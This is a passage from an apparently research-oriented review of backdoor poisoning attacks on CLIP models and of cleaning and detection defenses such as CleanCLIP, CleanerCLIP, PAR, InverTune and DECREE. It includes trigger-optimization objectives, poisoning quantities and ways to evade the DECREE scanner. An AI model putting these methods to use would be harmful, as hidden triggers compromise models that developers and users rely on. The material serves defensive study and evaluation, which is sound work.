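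The clean images contain no patch under either loss, however, so the objective does not penalize the backdoor directly. Fine-tuning removes it as a side effect of changing the encoder, partly through forgetting. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned with the self-supervised loss alone, the ASR of a patch attack fell below 1%, but clean accuracy fell from 19% to 13%. They attribute both drops to the model forgetting how images and captions match, including the match the attacker planted. The contrastive loss is meant to restore the correct matches. CleanCLIP therefore assumes that whatever maintains the backdoor differs from what the clean pairs reinforce.

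### The results in 2023

Bansal and colleagues first trained CLIP models from scratch on CC3M, with a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) as the image encoder and 1,500 poisoned pairs planted in the data with "banana" as the target. They then compared CleanCLIP with *plain fine-tuning*, which uses the same clean pairs but only the contrastive loss.

| Attack | ASR before cleaning | After plain fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
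|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 99.94% | 99.8% | 10.46% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 99.45% | 99.0% | 9.8% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.17% | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| Patch on images whose captions already mention bananas | 83.58% | 70.12% | 11.08% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, but it started at only about 19% because 3 million pairs is little data for CLIP. To test a more accurate model, they used OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs and reaches 59.6%. They planted a patch backdoor in it by fine-tuning on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. CleanCLIP, this time with 250,000 clean pairs, reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17% and left clean accuracy at 57%.

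These results were strong for 2023 but had limits. In the from-scratch models, removing the visible patch took a lot of clean data: its ASR was still 53% after cleaning with 10,000 pairs and 50% with 50,000, and fell to about 10% only with 100,000. The source of the clean pairs also mattered. Cleaning with MSCOCO left the patch with an ASR of 29% and removed the overlay completely, while cleaning with SBU Captions, a set of captioned photos from the web, left the patch at 2.5% and the overlay at 20%. Both sets lowered clean accuracy by about four points. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) later reported that existing cleaning methods fail even against simple triggers with a regular structure. If cleaning does lower the ASR, later training could still reactivate the backdoor.

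Bansal and colleagues ran no adaptive attack. They did write that their work might inspire attacks designed to stay potent under CleanCLIP.

### The idea behind BadCLIP

In the models trained from scratch, stamped photos formed a cluster far from ordinary pictures, including real banana photos. Bansal and colleagues measured a distance of 1.5 between the stamped photos and the real banana photos, almost as large as the distance between a stamped photo and its original. The model had learned to associate banana captions with real bananas and, separately, with the patch. Clean fine-tuning supports only the association with real bananas, so the association with the patch can fade.

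An attacker can avoid this by choosing a patch that the model already treats as banana-like. Liang and colleagues optimize the pixels of a small patch against a released, unpoisoned CLIP model, and only then poison the model. They give two reasons for this. If stamped images already lie near the banana captions, the poisoning needs to change the weights very little, which makes the backdoor hard to detect. If stamped images also lie near real banana photos, clean fine-tuning does little to remove the backdoor, because every genuine banana pair in the clean data reinforces the link between that region and banana captions.

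### The text term and the image term

Let $x_i\oplus b$ be an ordinary photo with the patch $b$ on it, $c^*_i$ a banana caption, $x^*_i$ a real banana photo, and $f$ and $g$ the two encoders of the released model. The text term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{t}=-\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x_i\oplus b),\,g(c^*_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(f(x_i\oplus b),\,g(c_j))/\tau}}$$

This is one half of the contrastive loss, which normally updates the model's weights on fixed images. Here the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch until the model scores a banana caption as a better match for the stamped photo than the other captions in the batch.

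If the patch brings a dog photo as close to the banana caption as a clean image is to its own caption, the pair's loss is small before any poisoning, and training on it hardly changes the model. An evasion term can weaken an attack in this way, but BadCLIP avoids the problem because its patch already produces part of the intended effect, and the poisoning only has to strengthen it.

The image term compares pictures with pictures:

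$$\mathcal{L}_{v}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i d\big(f(x_i\oplus b),f(x^*_i)\big)-\lambda_2\sum_i d\big(f(x_i\oplus b),f(x_i)\big)+\eta\Big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between vectors. Minimizing it moves the stamped dog photo toward real bananas and away from the same dog photo without the patch. Once the stamped photos are closer to the bananas than to their originals by a margin $\eta$, the term is zero and stops influencing the patch. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_t+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_v$. The attacker then stamps the patch on other photos, gives them real banana captions from the dataset, and fine-tunes the released model with the usual CLIP loss.

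The supplementary material of *BadCLIP* (2024) offers a proof that such a backdoor resists cleaning. Write $\theta$ for the poisoned weights, $P$ for the poisoned pairs and $\mathcal{D}_c$ for the clean pairs. One small step of clean fine-tuning, of size $\alpha$, changes the loss on the poison to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;P)-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;P),\ \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)\big\rangle$$

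If the two gradients do not point in opposing directions, their inner product is zero or positive and the poison's loss cannot rise. The algebra is correct, but Liang and colleagues infer that the gradients do not oppose each other from the resemblance between stamped photos and real bananas, and do not measure it. The argument also covers only the contrastive loss and leaves out the self-supervised term, which accounts for most of CleanCLIP's cleaning effect. It therefore explains BadCLIP's design but does not guarantee that the backdoor survives CleanCLIP.

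### What cleaning left behind

The experiment follows Bansal and colleagues' second experiment. Liang and colleagues took OpenAI's CLIP model, whose 59.69% accuracy matches that of the ResNet-50 version, and fine-tuned it on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The target was again "banana". They cleaned each poisoned model separately with plain fine-tuning and with CleanCLIP.

| Attack | ASR undefended | After plain fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
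|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| TrojVQA (patch optimized toward one banana description, plus a trigger word) | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| Sine-wave pattern (SIG) | 80.38% | 30.89% | 21.72% |
| Hidden message in the image (SSBA) | 50.28% | 3.80% | 4.13% |

The undefended column is the control that some of the defense papers in the previous section lacked. The middle column separates the effect of more training on clean pairs from the effect of the self-supervised loss. That loss lowered the ASR by another 47 points for the visible patch but only three points for BadCLIP.

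BadCLIP's headline advantage of 45 points is its lead over TrojVQA after CleanCLIP. TrojVQA's attacker has an easier task at test time because they also put a special word at the start of the class captions, which the user normally writes. BadCLIP's lead over the strongest rival that uses only an image trigger is 68 points.

Plain fine-tuning also cut ASR by a third here, whereas Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that it barely affected a visible patch (99.94% to 99.8%). One of several differences between the models is that the 2023 attacker poisoned the model from the start of training, while this attacker made a gentle change to a finished model. A backdoor planted that late may be easier to remove. If so, the older attacks look weaker in this table than they would in a model with poisoned pre-training data.

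### What each part contributes

Liang and colleagues removed parts of the attack and measured the ASR after CleanCLIP:

| Version | ASR undefended | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVQA, for comparison | 98.21% | 44.30% |
| Text term only | 98.52% | 74.47% |
| Image term only | 97.17% | 65.24% |
| Both terms | 98.62% | 87.56% |
| Both terms, with selected images | 98.81% | 89.60% |

All versions have about the same ASR without a defense, so undefended ASR doesn't show which one to use. With the defense, either term alone beats TrojVQA by 20 points or more, and the two together do better still. The last row refers to choosing which photos to stamp by mixing ones the model nearly takes for bananas, ones that are nothing like bananas, and random ones. This adds two points, which may be noise. The papers give no spread over repeated runs, and they report BadCLIP's undefended ASR as 98.81%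 in one place and 99.27% in another.

The captions also account for part of the effect. With the text term alone, a patch optimized toward template captions such as "a photo of a banana" had a 60.96% attack success rate after CleanCLIP, compared with 72.53% for one optimized toward natural banana captions. The visible-patch attack in the main comparison used template captions, so that comparison changes both the patch and the captions. A fairer baseline would pair an ordinary patch with natural captions.

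The paper also doesn't report a needed control, the ASR of the clean model on patched images. The text term optimizes the patch so that the unpoisoned model already classifies it as a banana, and Liang and colleagues describe the ideal trigger as one that works without any change to the model. If the patch came close to that ideal, part of the 89.60% would be a weakness of OpenAI's original model, which no backdoor removal method could be expected to fix. Poisoning does contribute, since the ASR rises with the number of poisoned pairs, up to 1,500. A tester who repeats this attack should also run patched photos through the original model, before and after the same cleaning. The result wouldn't change the risk to users, but it would help show how much of the 89.60% is due to CleanCLIP failing to remove the backdoor.

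### Other cleaning data and other uses

The attacker does not know which clean pairs the defender will use. BadCLIP's image term relies on them resembling the original training data, which seems a fair bet for a defender who wants to keep the model useful. Liang and colleagues tested it by cleaning with data from other sources:

| Clean data | BadCLIP | TrojVQA | Visible patch | Clean accuracy of the BadCLIP model |
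|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 89.60% | 44.30% | 17.13% | 53.98% |
| SBU Captions, 100,000 pairs | 87.21% | 49.01% | 10.51% | 49.52% |
| MSCOCO, 85,000 pairs | 79.96% | 41.39% | 21.83% | 49.17% |

Cleaning with MSCOCO worked best against BadCLIP, but four in five attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell by nine points. After cleaning with CC3M, the patch still had an ASR above 90% on drawings, cartoons and a set of photos chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

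Instead of zero-shot classification, many users freeze the image encoder and train a small linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its vectors for their own labeled images. Liang and colleagues did this with 50,000 clean ImageNet images. BadCLIP had an ASR of 99.14%, which fell to 66.40% if the encoder had first gone through CleanCLIP. No other attack they tested exceeded 0.18%, even without CleanCLIP.

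The image term probably explains the difference. A linear probe uses no captions, so the attacker needs stamped photos to lie near banana photos, not just near the words "a photo of a banana", and only BadCLIP optimizes for that. Ordinary backdoors can still survive in a linear probe, although Liang and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors cannot survive in downstream tasks. In the from-scratch models of Bansal and colleagues, an ordinary visible patch reached 89.81% in a linear probe, and CleanCLIP brought it down to 3.73%. The newer result shows that ordinary backdoors do not carry over to a linear probe when the attacker plants them by gently fine-tuning a finished model.

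### Getting past a detector

A cautious user might scan a downloaded model for backdoors before trying to clean it. The BadCLIP experiments use DECREE, a scanner that Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. DECREE needs some images but no labels, captions or knowledge of the target.

DECREE exploits the way a trigger flattens differences between images. Feng and colleagues stamped the same patch on 1,024 varied pictures. In a clean encoder their vectors had an average similarity of 0.29, and in a backdoored one 0.99. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes all images look alike to the encoder. With $a$ for a mask that sets how much of each pixel the patch replaces and $t$ for the patch's colors, it solves

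$$\min_{a,t}\ \|a\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(f(x_p\oplus(a,t)),\,f(x_q\oplus(a,t))\big)>0.99$$

A small patch is enough for a backdoored encoder because the backdoor provides a shortcut, while a clean encoder needs changes spread over much of the picture. DECREE scores each encoder by the size of the patch as a fraction of the largest possible size, and flags those that score below 0.1. On 444 encoders, 333 of them backdoored, it missed three backdoored encoders and flagged two clean ones. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose attacker had used captions as the target. Feng and colleagues attribute these misses to the many captions pulling the stamped images to slightly different places.

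They also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the backdoor while forcing stamped images apart from each other. On a small encoder, more weight on evasion gave these averages:

| Weight on evasion | ASR | DECREE score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.73% | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.60% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.90% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.00% | 0.276 | No |

BadCLIP evaded DECREE and kept a high ASR, which Feng and colleagues concluded an attacker can hardly do. Its undefended ASR was 98.81%, and its DECREE score was 0.136, above the cutoff and so classed as clean. The clean encoder scored 0.167, and four other attacks scored between 0.017 and 0.054. BadCLIP is within DECREE's scope because its trigger is a fixed patch that works on any image, the kind DECREE is meant to find.

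The adaptive attack failed because it had two contradictory aims, pulling every stamped image toward the target and pushing the same images apart. BadCLIP instead keeps the change to the encoder small. An attack on zero-shot classification also requires less similarity among stamped images than DECREE tests for, since the banana caption only has to be the closest of the 1,000 class captions to each image. That can happen while the images' similarity to each other is far below 0.99.

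The evidence, though, is one model's score, which lies between the cutoff and the score of the only clean encoder in the comparison. A defender could raise the cutoff to 0.15, and Feng and colleagues suggest a slightly higher one when the target is a caption. That would catch the published BadCLIP but miss the version with only the text term, which by the supplement's figures scores about 0.19, higher than the clean encoder. The image term seems to make the backdoor easier to detect, perhaps because it gathers the stamped images in one place. Small changes to the attack also affect the score. With template captions and no variation in the images or the wording, the text-only version scores around 0.05 and DECREE flags it. Even so, papers still use the fixed cutoff. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), on another attack on image encoders, applies DECREE at 0.10.

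### Was CleanCLIP at full strength?

The BadCLIP paper reports that CleanCLIP's clean set had 100,000 pairs, but the supplement reports 10,000. The discrepancy matters because beating a badly configured defense proves little. In the 2023 models trained from scratch, a visible-patch attack had an ASR of 10% with the larger set and 53% with the smaller one.

The cleaning in the BadCLIP experiments seems to have been reasonably strong. Liang and colleagues reduced the visible patch's attack success rate to 17.13%, close to the 17% that Bansal and colleagues reached with 250,000 clean pairs on what appears to be the same OpenAI model. The cleaning also lowered accuracy by more than four points, compared with less than two in the earlier paper.

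The standard CleanCLIP setting tested against BadCLIP was not the strongest that Bansal and colleagues had described. They found that giving the self-supervised loss more weight steadily lowered the ASR of an overlay attack, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. In another experiment, raising the weight eightfold lowered the ASR of a patch attack from about 25% to 14%. They also fine-tuned the whole image encoder on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images, which reduced the ASR of every attack they tried to 0.17% or less. That requires labels and turns the encoder into a classifier for one set of classes, so it suits only some users. The linear probe on BadCLIP doesn't test this defense, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Neither the BadCLIP paper nor its supplement reports results under a heavier self-supervised loss or full supervised fine-tuning, so these are good first tests for a defender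 looking for a simple defense. Newer cleaning methods such as CleanerCLIP are motivated by the failure of the standard setting.

By the standard of the previous section, BadCLIP is a good adaptive attack but probably not the strongest possible one. It attacks CleanCLIP's assumption, but it optimizes its patch against the released model without simulating the cleaning or using CleanCLIP's loss. Liang and colleagues have since extended it as BadCLIP++. The CleanCLIP and BadCLIP papers both use only one target, "banana". A banana has a distinctive color and shape that a small patch might imitate unusually well, so a tester should repeat the attack with several targets, including some without a distinctive appearance.

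### From a published model to poisoned web data

The attacker in these experiments controls the training and publishes the finished model, so the results apply directly to people who use unofficial copies of CLIP. Such a copy can have nearly normal accuracy, pass a DECREE scan and still misclassify nine in ten images stamped with the trigger after standard CleanCLIP fine-tuning.

Liang and colleagues say that their method can "effortlessly" become a data-poisoning attack, since it uses the ordinary CLIP loss. They are partly right, because a developer who downloads OpenAI's model and fine-tunes it on half a million scraped pairs does what the attacker did in the experiment. If 1,500 of those pairs carry the patch, the outcome should be similar. In the closest experiment to this case, the defender has the suspicious dataset, removes the 2,000 pairs that a clean CLIP model scores worst, and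 fine-tunes on the rest. BadCLIP still had an ASR of 89.03%, against 70.01% for the visible patch. Even this experiment assumes that the attacker knows which model the developer will start from, because the attacker optimized the patch on that model's weights.

A backdoor planted during pre-training from scratch might not resist cleaning. OpenAI's finished encoders represent the patch as similar to a banana, but a new model starts with random weights, so it has no such association at first. The patch would very likely still plant a backdoor, since Bansal and colleagues got an ASR above 99% with 1,500 copies of a patch of random noise. But resistance to cleaning depends on the stamped images lying among the real bananas. The new model might learn to represent the patch as OpenAI's model does, because both learn from similar web data, or it might treat the patch like any other.

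The poison amounts are also hard to apply to larger datasets. The 1,500 poisoned pairs were 0.3% of the 500,000 training pairs. In a 400-million-pair dataset, 0.3% would be 1.2 million pairs, thirty times the number that the 2023 study of web-scale datasets found an attacker could control cheaply. If the absolute number matters more than the rate, as in the 2021 backdoor experiments, the attacker would need far fewer. The BadCLIP experiments cannot show which matters more because they varied the number of poisoned pairs but not the size of the dataset.

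The missing experiment is to optimize the patch on one CLIP model, poison CC3M with it, train a different model from scratch on that data, clean the model with CleanCLIP, and compare the ASR with that of a random patch. This would take modest compute, since Bansal and colleagues trained their from-scratch models on two GPUs.

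## Newer cleaning methods and the attacks that followed

Since BadCLIP, researchers have proposed cleaning methods that go further than CleanCLIP. CleanerCLIP adds false captions to the training, Perturb and Recover pushes the whole model away from its poisoned state, and InverTune reconstructs the trigger and retrains only the neurons that react to it. In February 2026, Liang and colleagues published BadCLIP++, an extension of BadCLIP that CleanerCLIP barely weakened. Its best results require an attacker who controls the training. The paper also proves that clean fine-tuning fails against the backdoor, but the proof covers much less than a real cleaning run.

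### CleanerCLIP adds false captions

CleanCLIP changes a few words in each caption, which rarely changes the caption's meaning. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that such small changes cannot break BadCLIP's link between its trigger patch and the banana class, because the patch uses features that real image-caption pairs of bananas also use.

They add captions that are wrong on purpose. During cleaning, a program picks some clean pairs at random and splits each caption into subject, relation and object. From "a ripe banana on a white plate" it would make a short true caption, "banana on plate", and a false one with random replacements for the adjectives, the relation or the nouns, such as "sofa on ladder". The replacements are random because the defender doesn't know which word the attacker used. With $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $p_i$ for its short true caption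 and $n_i$ for its false one, the added loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_i,p_i)/\tau_p}}{\sum_{j}e^{\cos(u_i,p_j)/\tau_p}+\sum_{k}e^{\cos(u_i,n_k)/\tau_n}}$$

plus the same term with images and captions swapped. (The printed formula repeats the image's own false caption throughout the last sum, presumably a slip.) This is the contrastive loss with extra wrong answers in the denominator, and it comes on top of both CleanCLIP losses.

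No clean image contains the patch, so the effect on the backdoor is again indirect. A likely explanation is that the encoders have to represent details they could previously ignore, which moves the banana captions in the shared space, so a patch tuned to their old position no longer brings images close to them.

Xun and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's CLIP in the same way as the BadCLIP experiments:

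| Attack | ASR undefended | After plain fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP | After CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 99.27% | 96.22% | 69.87% | 17.85% |
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 91.28% | 62.14% | 1.88% | 0.45% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 68.7% | 40.45% | 13.29% | 12.84% |
| Sine-wave pattern (SIG) | 80.08% | 7.71% | 10.06% | 1.41% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 91.83% | 0.57% | 0.53% | 0.15% |
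| Hidden message (SSBA) | 50.08% | 3.82% | 3.87% | 1.06% |

CleanCLIP already handled most of the other attacks, and the false captions barely helped against the overlay, so the main evidence for them is their result against BadCLIP. After cleaning with false captions, the BadCLIP model had a clean accuracy of 51.29%, compared with 52.61% after CleanCLIP and 58.77% before any cleaning. "Banana" was still among the ten most likely classes for 28% of the stamped images after cleaning with false captions.

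The cleaning conditions were generous. The clean data were the same 500,000 pairs that the attack used, apparently without the poison, whereas the BadCLIP experiments used 100,000 at most. That may be why plain CleanCLIP left BadCLIP with a 70% success rate here but 90% in the BadCLIP experiments. Xun and colleagues also made false captions for 3,000 pairs per round against BadCLIP and for 1,000 against the other attacks. A real user wouldn't know which attack they were facing but could use 3,000 every time, since going from 50 to 3,000 lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

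The main text of the CleanerCLIP paper reports no adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker could craft the patch on a surrogate model already cleaned in this way, optimizing the patch toward the embeddings that the banana captions have after cleaning. Xun and colleagues also leave open how well the method works against triggers in the text.

### Do simple structured triggers beat CleanCLIP?

BadCLIP's attacker optimizes the patch on the victim's starting model. *Perturb and Recover* makes the more worrying claim that an attacker with no access to any model can get past CleanCLIP with plain patterns such as stripes, triangles or a watermark.

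CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss teaches the encoder to ignore whatever the image distortions add. The distortions add nothing that resembles stripes, but they probably include noise, and the standard visible-patch and overlay attacks use random noise as the trigger. CleanCLIP may therefore have done well in 2023 partly because it trained the model to ignore the kind of pattern its test attacks used.

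The researchers swapped the noise for structured patterns, fine-tuned a released CLIP model on the poisoned data, and cleaned it with CleanCLIP and with their own method, PAR:

| Trigger | ASR undefended | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Watermark text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

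The cleaned models all have a clean accuracy of about 53%, so the comparison is fair. However, it supports a weaker claim than the abstract's claim that existing methods are "not effective" against such triggers. CleanCLIP leaves two to four times as much of the backdoor when the trigger has structure, but it still cuts the striped patch's success by more than a third and the watermark's by more than half.

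Two further experiments test the explanation. In the first, the researchers progressively increased the weight on the self-supervised loss. This had steadily lowered the ASR of Bansal and colleagues' overlay attack, but it hardly changed the ASR of the striped patch, even at weights that clearly damaged accuracy. In the second, they added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions. CleanCLIP could then remove a striped overlay but still failed on the watermark. The second experiment is better evidence because it changes only the factor that matters under the explanation.

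The explanation is probably incomplete, though. PAR uses no strong distortions, yet it also does much worse on the structured triggers, going from 6.3% to 42.4% on the patch. Structured triggers may be harder for any method to remove. PAR also adds mild noise to its training images, so its good results on noise triggers could have the same cause as CleanCLIP's.

Tests of a cleaning method should include a structured trigger, since an attacker who can plant pairs needs nothing more to use one. Noise patches alone are an easy test.

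### Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

PAR keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and trains the working model to disagree with it. With $f$ for the image encoder during cleaning and $f_P$ for its frozen poisoned copy, the disagreement on a batch of clean images is

$$S_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(x_i)-f_P(x_i)\|^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_i),f_P(x_i)\big)$$

and $S_g$ is the same quantity for captions. The objective is

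$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_f\le\rho]\,S_f+\mathbb{1}[S_g\le\rho]\,S_g\Big)$$

The minus sign makes training increase the disagreement. Once the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\rho$, the term switches off and only the ordinary contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}$ remains, which repairs the match between images and captions. The clean pairs are meant to restore the correct associations without restoring the planted one.

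The researchers set $\rho$ to 2.15 so that PAR would have about the same accuracy as CleanCLIP. By the formula above, 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08, so an image's new vector is essentially unrelated to its old one, a far larger change than CleanCLIP is meant to make. A higher threshold removed the striped-patch backdoor completely but reduced accuracy somewhat. This removal worked even when the clean pairs came from an image generator, which is useful for someone with no trusted data.

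PAR's disagreement measure can rise even if the backdoor remains. The contrastive loss depends only on the angles between image and caption vectors, so rotating all the vectors from both encoders in the same way would raise the disagreement but leave the loss, the accuracy and the backdoor unchanged. Flipping the sign of every vector would even give the maximum disagreement of 4. Training evidently doesn't rely on such changes for the triggers in the table, because the ASR falls. As a natural adaptive attack on PAR, an attacker who controls the training could try to make them the easiest way to raise the disagreement.

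### Reconstructing the trigger

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, make use of a side effect of backdoors. For any model, one can search for a single small perturbation that makes it misread many different images. On a backdoored CLIP model, such a perturbation tends to push images toward the attacker's target, even though the search knows nothing about the target. The method has three steps:

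1. Find such a perturbation and see which caption the perturbed images move toward. That caption is probably the target.
2. Search for a small patch that also sends images to that caption while otherwise changing the pictures and their vectors as little as possible. This is an estimate of the trigger.
3. Run images with and without the estimated trigger through the model, find the neurons whose activity differs most, and fine-tune only those until they respond alike to both. Another loss holds the model's other image-caption similarities in place.

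InverTune cut BadCLIP's attack success rate from 98.36% to 0.49% and needed a tenth of the clean data that earlier methods used. This is a better result on BadCLIP than CleanerCLIP's, although the two papers used different setups. InverTune's clean accuracy averaged 54.96% over six attacks.

Each step of InverTune depends on the one before it, so an attacker has to break only one. If the perturbation drifts toward the wrong caption, InverTune reconstructs the wrong trigger and repairs the wrong neurons. Sun and colleagues observed that stamped images cluster separately from real photos of the target in the image space. An attack that places stamped images among the real photos would test whether InverTune needs that separation. BadCLIP already aims for this with its image term, but InverTune still defeated it. BadCLIP++ pursues the same goal with a more direct objective.

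### The BadCLIP++ trigger

BadCLIP's image term compares stamped photos with real banana photos and with their own originals. Liang and colleagues found this too sensitive to which photos happen to be in the comparison. In BadCLIP++ they put two conditions on the stamped photos as a group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tight}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f(x_i\oplus b)-\mu_b\|^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{center}}=\max\big(\|\mu_b-\mu_*\|^2-\epsilon,\ 0\big)$$

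Here $\mu_b$ and $\mu_*$ are the average vectors of the stamped photos and of real banana photos. The first loss pulls the stamped photos into one tight cluster, and the second moves that cluster to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of $\mu_*$. A text term, much like BadCLIP's, keeps the stamped photos close to banana captions. As before, the released model's weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts only the patch, which now looks like a small QR code.

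The attacker also mixes banana phrases into the photos' own captions to pass caption checks, and picks the pairs whose mixed captions are closest on average to real banana captions. An attacker who can only plant data can do no more than this.

An attacker who controls the training can add two more losses while poisoning the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,c)\in P}\big(1-\cos(f(x),g(c))\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_{n}F_n\,(\theta_n-\theta^0_n)^2$$

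The alignment loss ties each stamped image directly to its planted caption, more strongly than the ordinary contrastive loss does. The anchor loss keeps each weight $\theta_n$ near its released value $\theta^0_n$, and $F_n$ makes this constraint strictest for the weights that matter most to the model's ordinary tasks.

Liang and colleagues report that the DECREE scanner flagged BadCLIP++ 10% of the time, compared with 30% for BadCLIP and 80% for an ordinary visible patch, even though a tight cluster should be easy for it to find. The anchor loss may explain the low rate because it limits how much the encoder changes, but they did not run the detector with and without that loss.

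### What survives cleaning

Liang and colleagues repeated the BadCLIP set-up, with 100,000 clean pairs for the cleaning. Besides the methods already described they used TSC, a two-stage retraining method:

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% | 99.99% |
| BadCLIP | 92.50% | 89.60% | 1.61% | 96.57% |
| TrojVQA | 84.50% | 44.30% | 9.16% | 95.25% |
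| Visible patch | 64.52% | 17.13% | 38.77% | 93.89% |

Even the visible patch kept a 94% success rate after TSC, so surviving TSC is weak evidence of an attack's strength. The CleanerCLIP column matters more, because CleanerCLIP nearly eliminated BadCLIP but hardly affected BadCLIP++. This column also contradicts the abstract's claim of more than 99.90% success under all nineteen defenses. Clean accuracy after cleaning was between 53% and 56% for BadCLIP++, similar to the other attacks.

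CleanerCLIP's strength in this test is hard to judge. Liang and colleagues made false captions for 200 pairs per round, while Xun and colleagues had used 3,000 against BadCLIP because they judged smaller numbers too weak. Yet BadCLIP fell to 1.61% here, well below the 17.85% that Xun and colleagues reported with the larger number and five times as much clean data. The visible patch showed the opposite pattern, with 0.45% in their experiments and 38.77% here. Because the results differ so much in both directions, the two implementations are probably not equivalent. Unfamiliarity with CleanerCLIP doesn't explain the difference, since Siyuan Liang, the first author of both BadCLIP papers, also helped develop it. It would be worth rerunning BadCLIP++ against CleanerCLIP with 3,000 pairs or more before giving up on the defense.

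The retrieval results agree with the table. MSCOCO pairs had been the most effective cleaning data against BadCLIP, but after CleanCLIP used them, the newer attack's stamped images still retrieved a target caption first 96.62% of the time, compared with 58.90% for BadCLIP. With SBU Captions, both attacks stayed above 98%.

### What an attacker who only plants data gets

The table above evidently shows the version with both training losses, because its CleanCLIP figures for ASR and accuracy match that version in the ablation exactly. The ablation adds the parts one at a time:

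| Version | Control of training? | ASR undefended | After plain fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BadCLIP | No | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| BadCLIP with mixed captions | No | 63.22% | 51.37% | 23.95% |
| Center loss added | No | 84.30% | 81.83% | 55.08% |
| Tightness loss added | No | 91.82% | 89.61% | 66.23% |
| Selected captions added | No | 98.92% | 93.41% | 81.13% |
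| Alignment loss added | Yes | 99.99% | 97.34% | 99.98% |
| Anchor loss added (full BadCLIP++) | Yes | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

When the attacker does not control the training, BadCLIP++ survives CleanCLIP less well than the original BadCLIP, at 81% against 90%. Mixing the captions greatly reduced its persistence, and the new trigger losses and caption selection restored most of what was lost. An attacker who can only plant pairs therefore gives up some persistence with BadCLIP++ in exchange for captions that look less suspicious. Almost all of its improvement over BadCLIP under CleanCLIP comes from the alignment loss, which requires control of the training.

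The ablation doesn't test the new patch with ordinary banana captions, so it doesn't show whether a tight, centered cluster persists better than BadCLIP's original objective, all else being equal. It also leaves out CleanerCLIP, so it's unclear whether the version that an attacker could plant on the web would keep a 90% attack success rate under that defense or fall sharply as BadCLIP did. This is the most important number for a developer who trains on scraped data, and one more cleaning run would measure it.

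A separate experiment comes closer to the data-only case. Liang and colleagues crafted the poison on the ResNet-50 model and used it to poison four other models without the special training losses. With linear probes, the ASR was 98.74% on a CLIP model with a vision transformer, 78.87% on ALBEF, 86.11% on FLAVA and 76.92% on UniCL. BadCLIP's ASR was three to nine points lower on each. An ordinary visible patch reached 0.05% on the transformer CLIP but 31% to 51% on the other three. So the attacker doesn't need to guess the victim's exact starting model, which had been a weak point of BadCLIP as a data-poisoning attack. These models were not cleaned afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive cleaning.

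### Why clean fine-tuning might leave the backdoor alone

The argument in the BadCLIP supplement assumed that the gradients of clean fine-tuning and of the backdoor do not oppose each other. In BadCLIP++, Liang and colleagues try to derive this from the position of the cluster.

Let $\mu_o$ be the average vector of ordinary photos that don't show bananas. Write $r=\mu_*-\mu_o$ for the direction from those photos to the real bananas, and $e=\mu_b-\mu_*$ for the gap between the bananas and the stamped cluster. The argument represents clean training as a pull on banana photos along $r$, away from everything else. It represents backdoor training as a pull on stamped photos along $\mu_b-\mu_o$, which equals $r+e$. The two pulls agree if their inner product is positive, and

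$$\langle r,\ r+e\rangle=\|r\|^2+\langle r,e\rangle\ \ge\ \|r\|\,\big(\|r\|-\|e\|\big)$$

So they agree whenever the gap is smaller than the distance between bananas and other photos. For example, if that distance were 1 and the gap were 0.2, the inner product would be at least 0.8.

Training changes weights, however, and a pull on a vector becomes a change in weights through the network's Jacobian $J$, the matrix that describes how each weight moves each vector. Some directions are easier to move in than others. If $\kappa$ is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$, a measure of this unevenness, the condition becomes

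$$\|r\|>\kappa\,\|e\|$$

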